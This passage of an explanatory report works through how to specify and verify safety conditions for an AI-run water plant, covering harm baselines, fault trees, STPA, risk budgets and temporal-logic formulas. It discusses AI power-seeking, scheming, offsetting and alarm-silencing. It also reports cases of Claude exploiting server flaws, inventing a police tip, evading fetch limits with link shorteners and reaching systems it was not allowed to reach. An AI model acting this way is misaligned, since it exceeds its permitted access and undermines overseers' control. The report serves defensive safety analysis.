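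Causal harm is also hard to compute. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, but they expect the relevant models to have few variables. Even with only two options an hour, the plant's AI could act in 2^720 different ways over a month. Computing counterfactual harm requires only one alternative, the default. Richens and colleagues have calculated it for a model of an antipsychotic drug fitted to trial data. In that model, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit of treatment by only 2%.

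### How much behaviour reveals

The calculation for the drug relied on a known causal model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer without one could infer about the harm an AI expects to cause. They represent the AI's beliefs as a causal model and define its expected harm from a decision d, compared with a default d₀, as:

Ω = E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d)}]

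Y(d) is 1 if the person does well under decision d and 0 otherwise. Ω is therefore the probability, under the AI's own model, that the person does badly under d but would have done well under d₀.

The main assumption is "grounding", which means that the AI correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer must also be able to measure Y under both decisions. These data show how often each decision turns out well, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. From the definition, Ω must lie within these limits:

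max{0, E[Y(d₀)] − E[Y(d)]} ≤ Ω ≤ min{E[Y(d₀)], 1 − E[Y(d)]}

The theorem printed in the paper gives harm a lower limit of max{0, E[Y(d)] + E[Y(d₀)] − 1} and an upper limit of min{E[Y(d)], E[Y(d₀)]}, but these limits are inconsistent with the paper's definition. Under them, drug A's harm would be at least 0.3, although the drug harms nobody. The limits derived from the definition are 0 and 0.2, and the correct values for both drugs fall within them.

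Suppose 99.99% of residents stay healthy whether the plant follows the AI or the handbook. The expected harm from the AI is then between 0 and 0.0001 per resident, or between 0 and 100 people in a city of a million. The AI might harm nobody, or it might poison 100 people who would have stayed healthy under the handbook and protect 100 others who would not have. The data aren't enough to tell whether the expected number harmed is above 50. A model of how water reaches each district could narrow the range.

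These limits apply only where the AI is grounded. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if an observer knows that some mechanism has changed but not how, the AI's past behaviour does not rule out any decision it could make.

### Baselines in earlier work on side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to prohibit. They reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

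The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives an agent a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause. In one of the simulations, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent takes it off the belt because the person would eat it, which is irreversible. A plant AI with this baseline would have a reason to stop residents from drinking the reservoir's water.

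The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Using it removes the agent's incentive to interfere but creates an incentive to undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for departing from the baseline if the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, it can avoid this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

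Stepwise inaction compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the next baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. Comparing only current states misses delayed effects. For example, a toxin that takes six hours to reach the taps has not affected anyone's health one hour after its release. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without the latest action, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards, and compare the two.

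However, stepwise inaction also removes a reason to repair damage. If the AI opens the wrong valve at noon, the open valve is part of the baseline at one o'clock, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to close it. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein defined inaction as the AI never being switched on, in which case the plant's staff would be doing the dosing. If the AI is on but idle for an hour, perhaps nobody would be doing it.

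The penalty also needs a measure of difference from the baseline. If it depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of access to all possible states, a measure they call relative reachability. In their tests, combining this measure with stepwise inaction avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the amount of damage. They did not claim a complete solution, and averaging over all possible states of a city would be impossible.

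Recent definitions still differ in their baselines. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, say that an AI agent harms its owner if its actions cause a state worse for the owner than the starting state, but they do not formally define "cause". *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares each action with a null action. It counts only changes that the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse, and only if they affect a designated list of things, such as ledgers and databases.

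In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the expected value of a world where nobody deploys the agent as a baseline. Falling below this baseline is necessary for a catastrophe but not sufficient, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. They measure severity by also considering the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the baseline is worth 100 and the unrelated course 0, an agent that achieves 40 has undone 60% of what made the world good for people. This separates broken vases from disasters, but it uses a single total, so benefits in one region can hide poisonings in another.

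### Dalrymple's penalty for divergence

Dalrymple relies on the penalty for divergence to guard against propaganda. It measures divergence from the status quo in which no powerful AI acts, a baseline much like Armstrong and Levinstein's. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he gives a broader reason for the penalty, which is that the easiest plan to find might involve seizing power or controlling things unrelated to the task.

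He points out that the penalty gives the AI a new incentive to force events to follow the status quo it expects, because doing so reduces divergence. To counter this, he proposes leaving human decisions under Knightian uncertainty, so that the AI has to limit the largest divergence across a set of possible human behaviours. He says the most effective way to do that is not to interfere.

Whether he is right depends on how the comparison works. Suppose residents might draw 200 or 250 million litres on a hot day, and the AI can either leave water use unrestricted or cap the total at 200 million litres.

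| Compared with | Largest divergence, taps left alone | Largest divergence, use capped |
|---|---|---|
| A single forecast of 200 | 50 | 0 |
| What the same residents would have drawn without the AI | 0 | 50 |

If the model uses a single forecast, uncertainty about people makes control more attractive. Dalrymple's conclusion follows if the model instead compares each possible pattern of human behaviour with the status quo for that same pattern. This comparison is counterfactual, like the one Richens and colleagues use.

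Offsetting remains a problem. Suppose the AI removes lead that would have made 200 people ill. In the status quo, they would have stayed at home, but now they go to work, meet friends and change the city in small ways. The AI could reduce this divergence from the status quo by keeping them at home. A task that requires them to be healthy for the whole month would stop the AI from poisoning them again, but it would not protect everything they do while healthy.

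### Wei Dai's question

Dai asked how to define divergence so that the penalty permits useful work but not propaganda. Dalrymple had not answered in that discussion as of May 2024. Another commenter gave reasons to expect less manipulation but conceded that the reply "doesn't directly answer" the question. The commenter argued that propaganda might be unnecessary, since the plan already requires global agreement and much of the economy would probably be automated by then, and that a plan with a short time limit would be less likely to involve changing people's values.

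The definitions above also leave open which differences to count. If every physical difference counts, one changed pump setting may eventually alter the weather, and all plans look about equally bad. Comparing probabilities instead of individual events removes most of this noise, because a pump setting that moves a storm from Thursday to Tuesday need not change the chance of storms. But this comparison also misses an AI that poisons 100 people and saves 100 others. Comparing what happens to each resident reveals those victims, but in a very detailed model it also counts people who die in traffic accidents because a pump setting delayed a lorry by three seconds.

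A coarser causal model helps with accidents, because it can treat them as chance events that the pumps do not affect. The drafters could then measure divergence only on a short list of variables, such as each resident's intake of toxins and the staff's ability to take over. This is probably enough for the plant, because it permits ordinary dosing, and a fixed list of messages separately prevents most persuasion. For an AI that advises people, the variables would have to include what those people believe, and measuring how much their beliefs change cannot distinguish a sound warning from a manipulative one.

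## Tracing the routes from an AI's actions to a catastrophe

A short list of variables protects people only if it includes every variable through which the AI could poison them. Safety engineers look for such variables by starting from a loss they want to prevent and working back to the actions and failures that could cause it. They can then write rules about pumps and valves for a verifier to check, without having to express "poisoned" as a formula.

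### A fault tree for the plant

A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted outcome at the top. Engineers write the outcome's direct causes below it, then the causes of those causes, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. Logic gates join the levels, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, while at an AND gate they must all occur.

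Water engineers already use fault trees. *Integrated risk analysis from source to tap* describes one for Gothenburg, Sweden. Its top event is a failure to supply enough water or water of good enough quality. Lindhe, Rosen and Norberg report in *Fault tree analysis for integrated and probabilistic risk analysis* that a utility can compare the results with the level of risk it considers acceptable.

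For the AI-run plant, the top event could be that the water poisons more than 50 residents within 30 days. A small tree might have three routes to that event, with invented probabilities for one month.

| Route | Events that must all occur | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated reservoir | The reservoir is contaminated (1 in 100), the AI opens its valve (1 in 10) and the alarm fails (1 in 100) | 1 in 100,000 |
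| Chlorine overdose | The AI commands a toxic dose (1 in 100) and the automatic cut-off fails (1 in 1,000) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Untreated river water | The AI opens the bypass (1 in 50) and the chlorine alarm fails (1 in 1,000) | 1 in 50,000 |

Each row is a minimal cut set, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combination of failures that together cause the top event. If the events in a row are independent, the row's probability is the product of their probabilities. Adding the probabilities of the three rows gives 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 25,000.

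Independence is often a reasonable assumption for machines, but much less so for an AI. If the AI silences the reservoir alarm whenever it opens the valve, the alarm's chance of failing rises from 1 in 100 to certainty, and the total rises to about 1 in 970. The "1 in 10" for opening the valve also differs from a pump's failure rate, because the AI chooses when to open the valve. Cautious engineers could give a probability of 1 to everything the AI can command. The total is then about 1 in 480 if the AI can't interfere with the alarms, and 1 in 83 if it can silence the one at the reservoir. On this assumption, all the protection comes from things the AI can't control, so the engineers should probably work on those first.

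Engineers can also work forwards with an event tree. They start with one event, such as the AI opening the bypass, and add branches for whether the alarm sounds and whether the staff respond. Nuclear engineers combine the two methods, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### System-theoretic process analysis

Fault trees are good at finding combinations of breakdowns, but a plant can also poison people while every part works as its designers intended. For example, the pump might run as commanded and the AI might follow a handbook written before anyone built the bypass. Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for such cases. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages.

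In the first stage, the engineers name the losses and the hazards. A loss is any harm that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as the water killing or seriously injuring more than 50 residents. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The plant's engineers might name three hazards: water unfit to drink enters the mains, a district has no water, and the staff are mistaken about the state of the plant.

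The second stage is to map who controls what. The AI commands the pumps and valves and sends messages. The sensors send readings to the AI and the staff, and the staff can override the AI.

In the third stage, they consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The controller might not give the command, might give it when doing so causes a hazard, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might continue it for the wrong length of time.

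| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the chlorine dose | The river gets dirtier and the dose stays the same | The dose reaches a toxic level | The dose rises after the dirty water has passed | The storm dose continues for days after the storm |
| Open a reservoir valve | The plant keeps drawing from a polluted river | The reservoir is contaminated | The valve opens before the laboratory result arrives | The valve stays open after contamination begins |
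| Send the staff a message | Nobody hears about an alarm | The message calls a real alarm false | The warning comes after the water has reached the taps | Hours of repeated alerts teach the staff to ignore them |

In the fourth stage, analysts write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the AI opens the valve to a reservoir contaminated with a solvent. Its sensors may not detect the solvent, or it may be relying on a week-old laboratory result. It may have data showing the contamination but open the valve anyway because its objective rewards cheap water. Or the staff may have told it to open the valve after one of its own messages convinced them that the contamination alarm was false. None of these scenarios involves a broken part, and each needs a different remedy, such as a new sensor, an expiry date for laboratory results, a different objective or a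 rule about messages.

### Four rules for the AI's commands

Reversing a hazard gives a requirement, such as "unfit water must not enter the mains". A verifier still can't check that requirement, because "unfit" is nearly as vague as "poisoned". *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such requirements into rules about an AI's commands.

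Their example is an AI agent that tells a user's colleagues about a medical appointment while rescheduling meetings. They use steps adapted from STPA to derive two requirements, one about privacy and one about keeping people informed, and rewrite them as rules. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient, and after every change to an event the agent must immediately email each attendee once. A program outside the agent would intercept each command and block any that breaks a rule. They tested the idea on a formal model in Alloy, a tool that tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

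The same approach might give the plant four rules:

1. The chlorine feed, divided by all the water entering the mains (including any from the bypass), stays between 1.2 and 5 milligrams per litre.
2. A reservoir valve opens only if a laboratory has passed a sample from that reservoir in the past 24 hours.
3. If the contamination alarm sounds, the AI's next command closes the valve to the source in use, and no command reopens it until the staff record a clean sample.
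4. The AI sends only messages from a fixed list, with figures copied from the sensors, and never changes an alarm threshold.

A verifier can check all 720 decisions against these rules using flow readings and laboratory records, without a model of how poisons affect the body. However, the claim that an AI obeying the rules won't poison people depends on the hazard analysis, which the proof does not cover. The rules also rely on their inputs to capture part of what "poisoned" means. Rule 2 depends on what the laboratory tests for, since a test for bacteria would pass water full of arsenic. Doshi and colleagues have the same difficulty with their labels, because an appointment wrongly labelled "public" would get through.

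They chose an agent with a single task because, they say, it is hard to state any precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

### Hazard analysis and risk models for frontier AI

Several groups have tried anyway, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the field as at an early stage compared with mature practice elsewhere. Mylius found that the leading AI companies mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use, and identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

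He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is good evidence that the method finds defects other people miss, but it doesn't show how many the method misses.

The software engineers use for the analysis can introduce hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analyses. It identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a set of guiding principles that changes between runs.

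Other researchers put numbers on the routes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product:

risk = how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events × the probability that it runs to completion × the harm if it does

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $3 million. The expected loss is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $6 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises to $18 million. In practice, Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges instead of single figures and combine the ranges by simulation.

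Numerical risk estimates can be compared across industries. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Over the plant's 720 hours, the same rate would allow a chance of about 1 in 1.4 million, less than a fiftieth of the 1 in 25,000 from the fault tree.

They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. They acknowledge that data on harm caused by AI are scarce, which makes the models hard to check. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, so it would be of little help with gradual disempowerment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that current methods often treat each route separately, so they can miss how routes combine. At the plant, a slightly low chlorine dose and a slightly open bypass might each be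 harmless alone but be dangerous together.

### A budget of 1 in 10,000

The most detailed attempt to divide a probability among routes is a fictional safety case from August 2026. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people in factories and laboratories. The company is considering using an AI agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write the robots' software.

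The main claim is that using the agent for three months has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. Harm is unacceptable if it includes a death, more than one casualty or a loss of over $10 million at any time during the products' lives. The safety case then divides this 1 in 10,000 limit into shares.

| Source of harm | Largest allowed probability | Chances per million |
|---|---|---|
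| All sources | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| No malice: the AI's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | 25 |
| No malice: the AI's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | 25 |
| Scheming, through the robots' software | 1 in 40,000 | 25 |
| Scheming, through the company's other systems | No figure | No figure |

"Scheming" means that the AI covertly pursues a goal the company doesn't share. The first two divisions add up (50 + 50 = 100 and 25 + 25 = 50), but the last does not, because the route through the robots' software takes the whole scheming allowance of 25 chances per million. That leaves nothing for the other route, where the agent might siphon off money, alter contracts or corrupt the evidence in the safety case itself. If that route received 5 chances per million, the software's share would have to fall to 20, or 1 in 50,000. Barrett and colleagues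 say they have not yet set these allocations.

Within the software route, the company relies on code checks to catch sabotage and on physical limits to stop a sabotaged robot from hurting anyone. The target detection rate for the code checks, E, also has no value yet. If the agent is certain to attempt sabotage, the checks miss 1 attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 200 of those missed, the chance of harm is 1 in 40,000. But if every attempt that gets past the checks also defeats the physical limits, the chance is 1 in 200. Barrett and colleagues list a similar problem, a weakness shared among the code checks, as an open objection.

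None of these figures is an estimate of actual risk. The exercise leaves the arguments about malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, most of the evidence on the new controls has not been gathered yet, and the 1 in 10,000 target is not derived from anything. The imaginary company therefore stopped deciding whether to use the agent and instead considered whether to pay for more work on the controls. Writing the budget down was still useful because it makes the missing allocation easy to see.

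The shares can be added only if every harmful sequence of events belongs to at least one branch, because leaving a sequence out would make the total too low. Counting a sequence twice would only make the total too high. Barrett and colleagues assign a sequence with mixed causes to the branch of its dominant cause, but acknowledge that they have not tested this rule.

### Routes that nobody listed

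A list of routes therefore supports only this bound:

P(catastrophe) ≤ sum of the listed routes + P(catastrophe by an unlisted route)

The probabilities of the plant's three routes add up to 1 in 25,000. If the engineers have overlooked a fourth route with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true total is about 1 in 960, and more precise estimates for the first three would barely change that total.

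Barrett and colleagues found omissions in their safety case when they compared it with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations. They had not considered that the AI might influence staff or help an outsider gain access to the company's systems. They also note that working with the AI for a long time could change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. They rate that objection as serious and say that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve it.

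Flint's water crisis is a well-known example of a missed route. In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated lake water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River instead. The river water was more corrosive, and the city did not add a chemical to control corrosion. Lead leached from old pipes into drinking water.

An AI could make the same change without breaking any of the four rules above. The chlorine dose could be within its limits, the new source could pass its laboratory test, and the AI could send only permitted messages. The hazard "unfit water enters the mains" would not cover the case either, because the water picks up the lead after it leaves the plant. *Risk Assessment and Decision Support for Managing Drinking Water Systems* (Lindhe, 2010) recommends analysing the whole system from source to tap, so that engineers don't overlook interactions between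 its parts. The danger in Flint came from such an interaction, between the new source and the old pipes.

Engineers had known for decades that corrosive water dissolves lead, so anyone who worked back from the loss and asked how lead could reach a tap would have found this route. The plant's drafters can now add a fifth rule that forbids the AI to change the source until tests show that the new water won't corrode the pipes. They also need to add corrosion to the world model. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that hazard analysis, simulation and monitoring often rely on different models and assumptions, so a route can appear in the analysis and still be absent from the model that the verifier uses.

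An AI can also find routes that its designers never considered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
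- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude filled in a police department's form with an invented tip. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo notes that the report doesn't say how many incidents there were or what share of test runs had them. The cases therefore show that these routes exist, but not how often Claude takes them.

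In the link shortener case, Anthropic had limited what the tool could fetch, and Claude got around the limits with requests that the tool still allowed. The plant's rules for commands have similar gaps. Rule 2 stops the AI from opening the valve to an untested reservoir, but not from lowering the pressure in the mains until dirty groundwater seeps in through cracks.

Sometimes the engineers are wrong about which commands the AI can give. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. According to the test instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. An STPA based on those instructions would have left out every action that involved the internet. Anthropic's first search for such incidents was also incomplete.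 It covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed other transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no more cases of similar or greater severity.

After the October report, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools work reliably. This blocks all four kinds of action, and any others that depend on live access, without anyone having to list them. The plant's AI needs a connection to the pumps to run them, but the plant can restrict it to the few pumps, valves and messages it needs, and then test that nothing else responds. The engineers would then have a complete list of the commands the AI can send, but not of their consequences.

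They could also estimate how many routes they have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 routes, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 routes are also 60% of all routes, the total is 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that all routes are equally easy to find, and it underestimates the total when both teams overlook the same obscure routes, which a capable AI might well find.

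### DNA synthesisers and narrower promises

Drafters can avoid listing every route to harm by making a narrower guarantee. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, cannot make certain pathogens.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, objected in 2024 that nobody can model whether a DNA sequence is harmful. He was responding to a broader proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to show, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about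 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A sequence could also do harm in other ways, such as if someone inserted it into a person's own DNA.

A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the one that had been made. Nobody had proposed simulating human bodies, and the guarantee in the synthesiser example was only that the machine could not make certain pathogens. The machine can enforce this by comparing each order with a list, which requires no model of the body. Engineers would still have to prove that the comparison is correct and that nobody can bypass it, but those are properties of software and hardware.

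The reply is right about the synthesiser, but it doesn't make the broader proposal work, because bounding harmful use for any sequence requires some way to judge sequences that nobody has seen before. One cautious way is to refuse every sequence that scientists don't already know to be harmless, which would also avoid the simulation but would block a great deal of legitimate research.

The narrower property leaves several routes open. It does not cover a pathogen that is missing from the list, including one that nobody has created yet. It may not cover an altered version of a listed pathogen, if the machine looks only for close matches. To decide how much alteration to allow for, the drafters have to know which changes leave a pathogen dangerous, which is a smaller version of the modelling problem Dickson described. Someone could also order harmless-looking pieces from several machines and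 join them later. No single machine would have made the pathogen, so the proof for each machine would still be correct. The proof also does not cover synthesisers built without the safeguard, and one of these would be enough to make a listed pathogen.

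## Writing the condition: time limits, probability limits and model error

A DNA synthesiser can come with a proof that it never makes a listed pathogen, but nobody can prove that a water plant will never fail, because rivers flood and pipes burst whatever the AI does. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple accepts that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence causes a catastrophe, so he proposes guaranteed limits on the probability of one. The drafters therefore have to choose a deadline and a probability limit as well as an event, and both numbers affect what the AI has reason to do.

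### The condition as a formula

Probabilistic temporal logic is a notation for stating when events happen and how likely they are. PRISM's *Property Specification*, part of the documentation for a program that checks such statements against a model, uses these symbols among others:

- F means that something happens at some point, and F≤720 that it happens within 720 steps.
- G means that something is true at every step.
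- A U B means that B happens eventually and A is true until then. A W B is the same, except that B may never happen, in which case A stays true for good.
- P≤p [ ... ] means that the probability of whatever is in the brackets is at most p.

With one step per hour, the condition for the plant is:

P≤0.0001 [ F≤720 (victims > 50) ]

In words, the probability that the water kills or seriously injures more than 50 residents within 720 hours is at most 1 in 10,000. The probability limit is the same as in the fictional RobotCorp safety case and is just as arbitrary here.

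The notation can also express rules about order. The rule "after an alarm, the valve stays closed until the staff take a sample" needs W, because U would also require the staff to take a sample eventually, which the AI can't guarantee.

Some models are left partly unspecified, for example by listing what the staff might do without giving probabilities. PRISM then compares an upper limit with the highest probability that any way of completing the model could produce. The drafters have to fix the AI's plan before running this check, because otherwise the formula requires the plant to be safe whatever the AI does.

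### What each requirement prevents

Dalrymple lists several requirements for a task that an AI can safely try to maximise. One is that the measure of success should have a lowest and highest value, or simply be yes or no. Without a highest value, a tiny chance of an enormous score can outweigh everything else. If the plant's AI earned a point for every kilogram of impurities it removed, it would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of 10 billion points, worth 10,000 on average, to a certain 1,000.

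Once there are 51 victims, a yes-or-no measure gives the AI no reason to prevent the 5,000th. The drafters can add stricter probability limits for larger disasters, such as 1 in a million for more than 5,000 victims. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar device, the societal risk curve, which sets how often a society will accept harms of each size.

The measure should also apply to whole trajectories, including the AI's actions, because otherwise "the ends may always justify the means". A formula that covers only hour 720 would be satisfied even if the AI locked the staff out for three weeks of the month and then let them back in. The plant's formula avoids this problem for deaths and injuries because the count of victims never goes down, so the count in each state includes all earlier victims. The drafters can record actions in the same way, with a variable for whether the AI has ever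 silenced an alarm.

With a fixed end time, gaining power helps the AI only if it can use that power before the time runs out. Dalrymple prefers a shutdown timer to a shutdown button because an AI may have reason to stop people from pressing a button, while a timer runs out whatever the AI does. People can then change course at each deadline, if most of them are still physically and mentally intact.

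The timer weakens the incentive to gain power but doesn't remove it. An AI that could lock the staff out within an hour would have 719 hours left to benefit. Another AI with no deadline could offer it help now in return for hidden access to the plant later. A deadline also doesn't limit how many times the city renews the arrangement. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a month, ten years of renewals carry a total risk of about 1.2%.

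### The 98% cap

Even with a yes-or-no measure and a deadline, an AI that maximises its chance of success can nearly always raise that chance by gaining more power. Dalrymple therefore caps the probability that earns credit, for example at 98%. If the task is to supply every district with clean water all month, the AI then gets no extra credit for raising its chance of success above 98%.

| Plan | Chance of success | Score without a cap | Score with the cap |
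|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant by the handbook | 98.5% | 98.5 | 98 |
| Also take over the power grid to prevent blackouts | 99.9% | 99.9 | 98 |

With the cap, the AI gains nothing by taking over the grid, but the two plans now tie, so it has no reason to leave the grid alone either. The penalty for diverging from the status quo has to break the tie. The cap also fails if ordinary plans can't reach it. If the handbook gave only a 97% chance of success, taking over the grid would still add a percentage point. The drafters therefore need to know what an ordinary plan can achieve before they set the cap.

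The condition needs a cap on the probability of completing the task and a separate, much stricter limit on the probability of catastrophe. Dalrymple introduces the 98% cap shortly after suggesting "did a 'catastrophe' occur, or not?" as a possible measure, so a reader could easily apply the cap to that question as well. That would be far too lax, because a 2% chance of mass poisoning each month is 200 times the plant's limit and adds up to a chance of more than 1 in 5 over a year.

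The stricter limit can bring back the incentive the cap removed. If spills upstream cause a mass poisoning in one month out of 5,000 under every ordinary plan, the AI can meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 only by gaining more control over the river. The drafters can avoid this by counting only harm the AI causes, or by setting a limit the staff already meet without the AI.

### Sets of probabilities

A limit of 1 in 10,000 also raises the question of whose probabilities the verifier should use. Dalrymple represents Knightian uncertainty with credal sets, which he describes as an extension of ordinary probability that uses ranges in place of single values. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions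 over what happens next. A model with no Knightian uncertainty returns a set with one member.

The condition must hold for every model m in the set M:

max over m in M of P_m(more than 50 victims within 720 hours) ≤ 0.0001

Suppose nobody knows whether an old pipe connects the backup reservoir to a landfill, and the AI's plan uses that reservoir.

| Model | Chance of mass poisoning, per million | Within the limit of 100? |
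|---|---|---|
| No connecting pipe | 10 | Yes |
| Connecting pipe | 170 | No |
| Average, with equal weights | 90 | Yes |

A verifier that averages the two models approves the plan, and one that checks the worst case rejects it. The average passes only because someone gave the pipe a 50% chance of existing. Above about 56%, it would fail too, and no records show which figure is right. Checking the worst case doesn't require anyone to choose a probability. The city can also act on the rejection, for example by sending someone to look for the pipe.

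It is hard to decide how wide the set of models should be. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 plan summarized it as a hope that the set is wide enough for at least one model to reveal any harmful plan, but narrow enough for some useful plans to pass. If the set allowed every physically possible movement of molecules, however improbable, no plan would pass. The commenter thought that if the idea worked, it should work in a very small example, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and intended to produce one.

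### When the model is wrong

Checking every model in the set doesn't help if the real city behaves like none of them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that a plan meets the condition in the model for n steps. The plan then meets the condition in the real world with probability at least:

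(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 100,000 and n is 720, this is about 99.3%. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 0.7%, which is some 70 times the plant's limit of 0.01%. To meet the limit, ε has to be about 1.4 in 10 million, assuming the proof rules out mass poisoning completely within the model. If the proof allows a probability of 1 in 20,000, only half of the limit remains for model error, and ε has to be about 0.7 in 10 million.

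An error rate of 1.4 in 10 million means one error in about 800 years of hourly predictions, so nobody could confirm it by watching one plant. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the engineers would need roughly 2,500 years of records without an error. They could pool records from many plants, but only if the same model applied to all of them.

The bound is pessimistic in that it treats every error as a catastrophe. If only one error in 1,000 led to a mass poisoning, an ε of 1 in 100,000 would be more than good enough. But the drafters shouldn't count on such a low rate, because an AI that searches for cheap plans may find the most damaging errors.

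The bound also applies only if ε covers every kind of error. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits a toxin already in the river, the model has at least a 1% chance of being wrong in the first hour. A more cautious model would lower that figure, for example by allowing for an unknown toxin in any source the laboratory hasn't fully tested, but better data on pumps and valves would not.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying shorter periods, after which the AI must pass a new check or hand over to a safe mode. This makes each check easier, but thirty one-day guarantees leave the same 0.7% uncovered as one guarantee for the month. The added safety comes from a monitor that compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to a backup controller when they disagree. The monitor helps only with errors that show up in the readings before anyone is hurt, which excludes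 the release of a toxin that no sensor detects.

### Safe sets

Switching to a backup works only if the backup can still prevent the disaster. Control engineers describe this with a safe set, the set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure for ever. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the idea to AI agents. They measure how far a state s is from failure with a margin ℓ(s), which is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it does its best from there:

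V(s) = max over policies of (min over all later times t of ℓ(s_t))

The safe set contains every state where V is at least 0.

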